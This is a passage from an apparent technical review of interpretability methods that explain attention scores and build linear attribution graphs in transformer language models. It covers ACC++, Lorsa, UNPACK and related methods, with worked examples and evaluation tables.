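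2. A weighted combination of the layer's own attention patterns moves the activation to other positions. Each feature learns its own weights for the heads.
3. A decoder writes the result to the stream at the destination.

Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on a position and another puts 0.2 there. A feature with weights of 1 and −0.5 for these heads moves (1 × 0.6) − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5 of its activation from that position. Negative weights let a feature subtract information. Many features that Jermyn and colleagues found attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

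The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features drew mainly on known induction heads. When the researchers allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence of attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads.

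However, a multitoken transcoder uses the original layer's attention patterns, so it can show what moves and between which positions but not why. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns with a separate method, QK diagonalization, which learns pairs of query and key features and lets each query feature interact only with its partner. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, however many features they trained, and it couldn't reproduce the original patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. They suspect it failed because each pair is limited to one query direction and one key direction.

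Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new query and key circuits instead of reusing the original model's attention patterns. Each of its many small heads writes along a single direction. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered a clear induction circuit, but little else because the model was too weak. By April 2026, the public website Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). Each attention node comes with a list of the query and key features that contribute most to its scores.

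Lorsa's attention patterns come from a replacement for the model's own attention, so their mechanistic faithfulness is again in question. Like multitoken transcoder features, each Lorsa feature can write in only one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this restriction splits a behaviour such as copying, which moves many kinds of information, across many features.

### Measuring causes after the softmax

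Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work on the original model and explain the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, starts with the singular value decomposition of a head's query–key matrix:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each u_k is a direction in the query-side stream, v_k is its partner on the key side, and σ_k is the strength of their interaction. The method then traces the query side as follows, and the key side in a similar way:

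1. Split the stream at the current position into the outputs of earlier heads, MLP layers and the embedding.
2. Project each output onto each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal.
3. Estimate each signal's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a range of inputs.
4. Remove the signals with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold τ.

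The averaging corrects for saturation. As the score in the opening example rises from 0 to 4, the slope averages about 0.12, and 4 × 0.12 gives the true change of 0.48.

Measuring the weight also accounts for competition between positions. Suppose the scores of 4 and 0 come from two signals. One adds 3 to both positions, and the other adds 1 to the first position and −3 to the second. The signal that adds 3 seems more important if we look only at the first position's score, but removing it doesn't change the weights. Removing the other signal leaves both scores at 3 and lowers the first position's weight from 0.982 to 0.5.

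Starting from the components that directly affect the logits, Franco and colleagues repeat this for each head they reach. The whole graph comes from a single run of the model, without replacement models or counterfactual prompts. Compared with their earlier method, ACC, which used a linear stand-in for the softmax, the new graphs for the indirect-object task are much smaller:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals in ACC++ |
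|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A language model wrote a description of each signal. A signal counted as interpretable if a language-model judge matched its description to text that strongly activated the signal significantly more often than to random text. This is a weak test, and the largest of the three models did worst on it.

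The graphs also differed between prompts. In GPT-2 small, they fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. When the correct name is second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and one of the name movers responds to that mark. When the correct name is first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Ge and colleagues had suggested something similar based on two prompts. In Pythia-160M, the graphs were instead grouped by the wording of the sentence. A single circuit for the whole task can therefore combine several mechanisms that share the same heads.

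The threshold τ affects what the graph includes, and Franco and colleagues set it with a heuristic. Suppose two signals each add 2 to the first position's score. If τ is 0.9, removing one signal lowers the attention weight to 0.88 and the search stops, leaving out an equally strong signal. If τ is 0.6, the search finds both. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so its paths stop at that layer.

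*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines the same circuit by splitting the weight matrices into parts. In one negative name mover head in GPT-2 small, parts of the query matrix that respond to prepositions and verbs interact with a part of the key matrix that responds to names. Ablating these parts shifted the head's attention as expected.

### Testing for a chosen feature

Singular vectors come from the weights, and nothing guarantees that each one has a meaning. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead begin with a feature that they want to find, such as an item's category. They collect queries q, keys k⁺ that match the query on this feature, and keys k⁻ that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

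ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ

For example, suppose the first number in each query and key is 1 or −1 depending on the category, and the second encodes something unrelated. The product of the first numbers is 1 when the categories match and −1 when they differ. The other products have the same averages for matching and differing pairs, so they cancel, leaving ΔC with a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its singular vectors give the directions that encode the category, and its rank, here one, gives the number of dimensions involved.

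In small attention heads trained on a task with known features, the method found the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. When the head had too few, features shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate the features.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B. Some of its attention heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In these heads, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one token to the other, far more than swapping them in a random five-dimensional space. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must use other features too.

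They also studied prompts that say which object is in which box and then ask where one of the objects is. Some heads used both the object's place in the order, which took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took nine or ten. Exchanging both moved most of the attention. Because the attention score is linear in the query, the researchers could calculate how much of it came from order, how much from identity and how much from neither. The remainder shows how incomplete the explanation is. But researchers have to know which features to look for, and if two features overlap, the split depends on which one they remove first.

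### When the score depends on distance

Most of these formulas use one query–key matrix per head. This works for GPT-2, but many newer models, including Pythia and Gemma 2, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score becomes

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{i−j} W_K x_j

where R_{i−j} is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The score is still bilinear at any one distance, but the matrix in the middle changes with the distance. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the rotation is 60 degrees per token. Their score is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and −1 at distance 3. Two features can therefore attract attention when they are close together and repel it when they are farther apart, even if nothing in the residual stream records their positions.

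Franco and colleagues recover a single matrix by applying the rotations to the stream vectors instead. This requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, which held in the models they checked. They can then use one singular value decomposition per head, but the vectors now depend on position and carry the effect of distance.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) directly study how attention depends on the distance between tokens. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. An attention score is then a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key parts, and the strength of each pair's interaction depends on distance. In one layer, a query part and a key part that are active on nearly every token interact most strongly at short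 distances. Ablating this query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query part had no distinguishable effect.

The same query part also interacts with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction is strongest at longer distances and helps several heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. So one part can contribute to different behaviours, depending on which part it interacts with and at what distance.

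These computations span several heads, which fits Jermyn and colleagues' evidence for attention superposition. But one of these heads already looks like a previous-token head when examined alone. Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed example of a behaviour in a real language model that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together.

### How far one head can be described

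A correct explanation of one attention weight on one prompt can reveal little about what the head does elsewhere. Luger and colleagues studied a few heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku over a broad range of text. Earlier work had found that one of them measures line width by attending from one line break to an earlier one. They found two other common behaviours in this head. In long words that the tokeniser splits, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret". In years split into "1" and three more digits, it attends from those digits to the "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

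For individual years, the QK attributions paired a feature for the three digits with a feature for the "1", which suggested that the behaviour covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, and neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated it. Knowing which features contributed on one example doesn't establish how the head will behave on others.

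Another head was hard to describe. It often attended between places and people, but it did not favor related names. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" instead of to "Modrić", who had played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

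They found the cause in the head's weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices are applied, that similarity is −0.47, while the similarity between the country and cities elsewhere is about zero. The head therefore gives lower scores to the country's own cities. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

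The pattern was much less clean on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features to that position, which can't be seen from the token alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the weight for Zambia but far below the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does with places, and some of its strongest examples don't involve places.

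They also examined one pair of positions at a time, which can miss rules that depend on positions competing for attention. A head could attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B just by giving A a higher score. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and one other position scores 0. B gets 0.018 of the attention when A is present and 0.982 when it isn't, but the QK attributions for B are identical in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

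## Linear graphs read from the model itself, 2024 to 2026

Transcoders and other stand-ins take a lot of compute to train, and researchers then have to check whether they work the way the model does. Some have tried to avoid both problems by building a linear description of the whole network from its own weights and activations. But many such descriptions can match the model's output exactly while differing in how much of it they attribute to each path.

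### One matrix per token

Golden froze every nonlinear step at once. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, writes attention, normalisation and gated activation functions in the form A(x)x, which is the input multiplied by a matrix that itself depends on the input. If we hold every A(x) at its value on one prompt, the entire model reduces to one matrix per input token:

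y = Σ_i J_i x_i

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, and y is the final vector that the model turns into logits. The sum matched the model's y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), also covered a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The method needs the linear layers to have no biases, which is true of many recent open models but not of GPT-2.

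The activation function SiLU, which Golden calls Swish, shows the limits of this match. At x = 2, SiLU multiplies its input by 0.88 and outputs 1.76, so the frozen version is 0.88x. At x = −2, the frozen version gives −1.76, but the true output is −0.24. The frozen version is also wrong about tiny changes around x = 2. Its slope is 0.88, but the true slope there is 1.09 because raising x also raises the multiplier.

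In a ReLU network, the multipliers stay at 0 or 1 over a range of inputs, so one matrix can be correct for a whole region. Golden calls transformers pointwise linear because their matrices are very different even for nearby inputs. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models, whose inputs are always tokens and never points between them. But replacing one token with another changes its embedding a lot, which also changes the attention patterns, normalisation scales and gates. The matrices for one prompt therefore can't be used to predict what the model would do if a single word changed.

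Golden also took the singular value decomposition of the matrices and found that one pair of input and output directions usually dominated. The stable rank, which is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, averaged 1.01 for the first token's matrix in Qwen 3 4B over 100 short phrases. In Llama 3.2 3B, for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest input directions resembled words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions resembled possible next words, such as "most" and "first".

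Golden took the matrices from a middle layer on the prompt "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real concepts. But the test used only one example for each of three models. A matrix dominated by one output direction also pushes almost any input the same way, so adding a fixed vector might have worked just as well.

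Linear descriptions that give exactly the same output can also divide the credit among the inputs differently. If the input is (1, 2) and the output is 3, the weights (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5) all fit, but they credit the first number with 3, 1 and 0 respectively. Real models, too, can have several descriptions that are exact on a given prompt. For example, when a Llama neuron multiplies 3 by 4, Arora and colleagues credit 6 to each factor, while Golden holds the first factor fixed and credits all 12 to whatever produced the 4.

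### Paths with a remainder

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, get a sum without freezing. They expand each nonlinear block with Taylor series and keep whatever is left over as an explicit remainder. If a block f reads the sum of two earlier outputs, a and b, they approximate f(a + b) once starting from a and once from b, then average the two approximations with weights that sum to one. They attribute each approximation to the path that produced its starting point. Doing this at every block turns a network with L blocks into 2^L paths plus a remainder.

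Take the earlier network whose stream starts at 1, whose first block adds 0.1x and whose second adds 0.1x². The second block reads 1 + 0.1 and should output 0.121. The table shows how this output splits when each Taylor series stops at the first derivative:

| Weights for 1 and 0.1 | Path through the second block only | Path through both blocks | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.0105 | 0.0505 |
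| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.0021 | 0.0109 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.0010 |

The remainder is smallest when the path through both blocks gets nothing, even though the first block's output affects the second block. In this example, adding the second derivative makes both approximations exact, so the remainder is zero for any weights and each of the two paths receives 0.121 times its weight. A small remainder is therefore no evidence that the division between paths is right.

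In a real transformer, the remainder generally doesn't vanish, however many derivatives the series include. Chen, Xu and colleagues describe their expansions as rewriting a network, not approximating it. But they found that the logits from the paths alone pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's logits, averaged over 100 sentences, though the closeness varied by model. The logit lens is the simplest expansion of this kind, with no derivatives and one starting point.

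The approach is most useful for paths that skip attention. These depend only on the current token, so researchers can compute them for the whole vocabulary without any text. In OLMo-7B, a path through one early MLP layer raises the logits of "-ing" endings. The researchers also read three-token patterns, such as "into account", from the first layer's heads. Ablating the heads lowered the relevant logits in every reported case, though by only 0.0001 for one head.

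They used the same tables to compare Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The score on a test for toxic text fell from 21.25 for the base model to 0 for the chat model, but the total probability of toxic word pairs in the tables barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. They conclude that chat training hid toxic knowledge without removing it. But the tables leave out attention, so this comparison could not have shown a change in how the model responds to context.

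### Passing credit backwards

If exactness doesn't decide how to divide the credit, a method needs rules for it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods, starts with the output value and hands it back layer by layer, trying to keep the total constant. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for transformers:

- A linear layer divides credit in proportion to what each input contributed.
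- An activation function passes all of its credit to its single input.
- Normalisation also passes credit straight through, as if its scale were constant.
- A product gives each factor an equal share.
- The softmax passes credit to the scores according to its slope and leaves the rest in a bias term.

The softmax needs a bias term because it gives positive weights even when all the scores are zero. This term can absorb nearly all the credit, which is another form of the saturation problem from the previous section. For example, if two scores are 4 and 0, the first position gets 98.2% of the attention. When one unit of credit reaches that weight, the rule assigns 4 × (1 − 0.982), or 0.07, to the score of 4 and the other 0.93 to the bias term.

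Following credit through the softmax still seemed to help. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of credit, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the two curves of model confidence. On Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, the gap was 10.93 for their method, 7.85 for a version that freezes the attention patterns, and −0.07 for random scores.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, freeze the attention weights but return a graph as well as token scores. Every node is the residual stream at one position after one block, and the edges are the terms that add up to it. If y is the sum and z is one term, the term's score is

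max(|y| − |z − y|, 0)

where |·| adds up the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by the total for all terms gives each term's share. The method starts at the final position, keeps the edges above a threshold and repeats the process at the nodes they come from.

Suppose two terms are (6, 2) and (−2, 0), which add up to (4, 2). The first scores 6 − 2 = 4. The second scores 0 because 6 − 8 is negative. The graph would leave out the second term even though it reduced the first coordinate by a third. The scores don't depend on which token the model predicts, so they measure influence on the stream rather than on a particular answer.

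Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 indirect-object prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. The graphs contained most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but also several heads that were active on almost every prompt. These largely disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied the method to multilingual models, also notes that it tends to find generic components and larger circuits than path patching does.

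The greater-than task shows a limit of this subtraction. The important heads were as active on Hanna and colleagues' counterfactual prompts, where the start year ends in 01, as on the original prompts. They became less active only when the start year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the chosen contrast. But the two methods measure different things. The heads copy a start year on both the original and the 01 prompts, so their activity stays the same even though patching detects the change of year.

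### Attention and MLPs as one kind of lookup

*Every Component Is a Lookup*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, introduces UNPACK, a method that combines a graph of components with signed credit. UNPACK treats attention heads and MLP layers as the same operation, φ(S)U. The scores S determine how strongly the component selects each entry, φ turns them into weights, and U holds the values to add up.

| | Attention head | MLP layer |
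|---|---|---|
| Entries | Earlier positions | Neurons |
| Scores S | Query–key products | Inputs to the neurons |
| φ | Softmax | Activation function |
| Values U | Vectors read from each position | Fixed output weights of each neuron |

UNPACK holds the weights φ(S) at their values on the prompt. Unlike most graphs with frozen attention patterns, it still passes credit to whatever produced the scores. It begins with each component's direct contribution to the target logit, measured relative to the average logit or to a competing token's logit. Then it repeats two stages:

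1. Divide a component's credit among its entries, in proportion to how much each one added in the relevant direction.
2. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced its score or its value.

In an MLP layer, the values are fixed weights, so all the credit goes to components that fed the neurons' inputs. In an attention head, the credit is split equally between the components that fed the query, the key and the value. The query branch continues at the current position, and the key and value branches continue at the attended position. Every path eventually reaches a token embedding, where the credit accumulates.

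For example, suppose a head has a credit of 9 and attends to two positions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, whose values have sizes of 10 and 7.5 in the relevant direction. The positions supplied 6 and 3, so they receive those amounts as credit. The first position passes 2 to each branch. If two earlier components contributed 3 and 1 to the score through the key, they receive 1.5 and 0.5 from the key branch.

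This division goes wrong when contributions nearly cancel. If a component has a credit of 2 and its inputs contributed 5 and −4, dividing in proportion to the total of 1 would give them credits of 10 and −8, and a few such steps would produce enormous numbers. Chen and colleagues don't let the denominator fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The inputs then receive 1.39 and −1.11, which add up to only 0.28, so most of the original credit of 2 is lost.

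### What the model determines and what it doesn't

Chen and colleagues argue that two assumptions are enough to define the graph: the residual stream is a sum, and every component has the form φ(S)U. These assumptions determine which components connect and how much each one adds to a score or value, once the normalisation scale is fixed. But the amounts of credit also depend on several conventions.

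The equal thirds are one of these, and nothing in the model makes a third more correct than a quarter or a half. Achtibat and colleagues also divide products equally, but one multiplication at a time, so the value and the attention weight each get half. Whatever remains of the attention weight's half after the softmax is then split between the query and the key, which get at most a quarter each.

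The floor is another convention, and it applies often. It is set at 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values, so it takes effect whenever opposing contributions make up more than a tenth of that sum. Contributions of 9 and −1, for example, total 8, which is exactly at the floor. Without a floor, token attribution did no better than chance. Any setting from 0.2 to 2 worked, but the test only ranked tokens in 15 short prompts, so it doesn't show that the paths between components are equally stable.

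The third choice is which direction to use in the first stage. After the first step, UNPACK compares each entry with what the component's layer wrote. Using the attention weights alone would overstate the contribution of the first token, which receives a lot of attention but adds little to the stream. On the indirect-object task, using only the attention weights ranked the first token highest on 32% of prompts, while UNPACK's rule never did.

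UNPACK also divides the credit for a score among components in proportion to how much each adds to it. It can therefore give credit to a component that raises every position's score equally, even though this has no effect on the attention pattern. If that component adds 3 to a score and another adds 1, the first gets three quarters of the key branch's credit.

### Tests of the graph

Chen and colleagues tested the strength of connections against ablation in five Pythia models. For attention, a component's score measures how much its contribution to a head's attention scores varies between positions, which avoids the problem just described. For MLP layers, it is the length of the component's contribution to the neurons' inputs. They removed each chosen component from the input of all later attention blocks, or of all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The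 table gives the average rank correlation within layers:

| Model | Components tested | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are strong, but the researchers used only about five components per layer, which they chose to cover a wide range of scores. A component that writes a long vector also tends to have both a high score and a large effect when removed. More importantly, these scores come before the backward division begins, so they can't support the equal thirds or the floor.

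The indirect-object circuit tests the division itself. On 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues started from the receiving heads of each known connection and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received in the expected branch:

| Receiving heads and branch | Sending heads | Median rank without layer 0 | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, query | S-inhibition | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition, value | Duplicate-token | 1 | 1 |
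| S-inhibition, value | Induction | 2 | 5 |
| Induction, key | Previous-token | 3 | 7 |

The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of cases, and their ranks differed by branch. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among inputs to their keys. However, the researchers were looking for connections they already knew about. The strongest input to the induction heads' queries came from duplicate-token heads, which was not one of the three kinds of connection they set out to recover. Testing for known connections doesn't measure how many others with equally high ranks are spurious.

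On the greater-than task, each of four claims about the circuit named at least one component that ranked in the top four, again excluding layer 0. Other named components ranked much lower, including one of the six heads that supposedly feed MLP 8, which ranked 31st.

Chen and colleagues evaluated token attribution in GPT-2 small on 300 sentences, using Achtibat and colleagues' test. UNPACK scored 0.085, Information Flow Routes 0.084, AttnLRP 0.066 and random ranking −0.001. UNPACK's lead over Information Flow Routes is too small to be a reason to prefer it. Information Flow Routes achieved its similar score without using the identity of the predicted token, so high scores may mostly reflect finding tokens that matter for any prediction.

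Signed credit can also show effects that this test doesn't measure. In the indirect-object prompts, the second "Bob" triggers the mechanism that suppresses "Bob". With "Bob" as the target, UNPACK gave the first occurrence 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In prompts with three different names, the name in the second position received 23.9% when it was the target. The gap between the two occurrences also appeared in all five Pythia models, and in three of them the second occurrence had negative credit. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to check these numbers against.

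### High credit on every prompt

The layer-0 heads that worsened the rankings turned out to receive high credit whether or not the model was doing the task. Chen and colleagues compared the indirect-object prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats. The table shows the average share of credit that five heads received as inputs to the S-inhibition heads:

| Head (counting from 0) | Role in the known circuit | A name repeats | No name repeats |
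|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate-token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | None | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Layer 0, head 10 | Duplicate-token | 12.09% | 9.08% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Duplicate-token | 10.82% | 14.65% |

Without the repetition, the first two heads lost almost all their credit, while the layer-0 heads kept theirs. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 heads to a bias term, which adds about the same thing on every prompt.

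A component's contribution can therefore differ from its causal effect. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit difference on both the task prompt and the control prompt, while component B adds 2 on the task prompt and 0 on the control. If we replace each component's output with its value from the control prompt, as path patching does, A has no effect and B has an effect of 2. A graph built from the task prompt alone would rank A above B because A contributes more, which is the wrong order for explaining the task.

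A's contribution is still real. Setting A to zero would lower the logit difference by 5, and in the Pythia experiments, removing early components from the inputs of later MLP layers did some of the greatest damage. Such components may be necessary for the model to work at all and still not explain why it treats one prompt differently from another.

The control can also miss real parts of a circuit. Two of the layer-0 heads in the table are duplicate-token heads, which Wang and colleagues included because of their causal effects. These heads write something at every position, so their credit can stay high even when what they write changes, much as in the greater-than comparison. A fall in credit is good evidence that a component is tied to the task, but a component whose credit stays steady may be tied to it too.

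UNPACK can build its graph without a counterfactual prompt, which is one of its main advantages over patching, but it needs one to separate the task from the background. Chen and colleagues say that no suitable control exists for the greater-than task, and they leave open whether contribution can identify a circuit without one.

### A cheaper map of attention

In *Attention as a Routing Graph* (September 2026), Manvi and Tajreen built a much simpler graph and tested its edges by intervention. They ignored MLP layers and scored each attention edge as the attention weight times the length of the value vector. Starting from the last token, they kept the 15 strongest incoming edges, moved to the tokens those edges came from, and repeated this for up to four steps.

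The score has no direction, so an edge can rank highly by moving a large vector unrelated to the answer. Unlike UNPACK, it also doesn't distinguish queries from keys. But building the graph takes one run of the model, while patching every head in GPT-2 small once takes 145.

Manvi and Tajreen checked the edges by setting their attention weights to zero, rescaling the remaining weights, and comparing the damage with that from zeroing random sets of the same number of edges. They measured damage using the correct token's logit for repeated patterns and the logit difference for the indirect-object task.

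| Task and model | Drop without the chosen edges | Drop without random edges | Failures in 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pattern, GPT-2 small | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Repeated pattern, GPT-2 Medium | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Repeated pattern, Pythia-410M | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Medium | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

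A prompt counts as a failure if removing the chosen edges did no more damage than removing random ones. This test is easier to pass than it looks, because most random edges carry very little attention. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that removing their chosen edges takes away far more attention in total, which explains an unknown part of the difference in damage. A fairer control would remove random edges that carry the same total attention.

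An incomplete graph can still produce a large gap, because breaking one necessary step of a mechanism can destroy the answer even if the graph is missing most of the other steps. On repeated patterns in GPT-2 small, the method almost always found three of the known heads but found later ones only sometimes.
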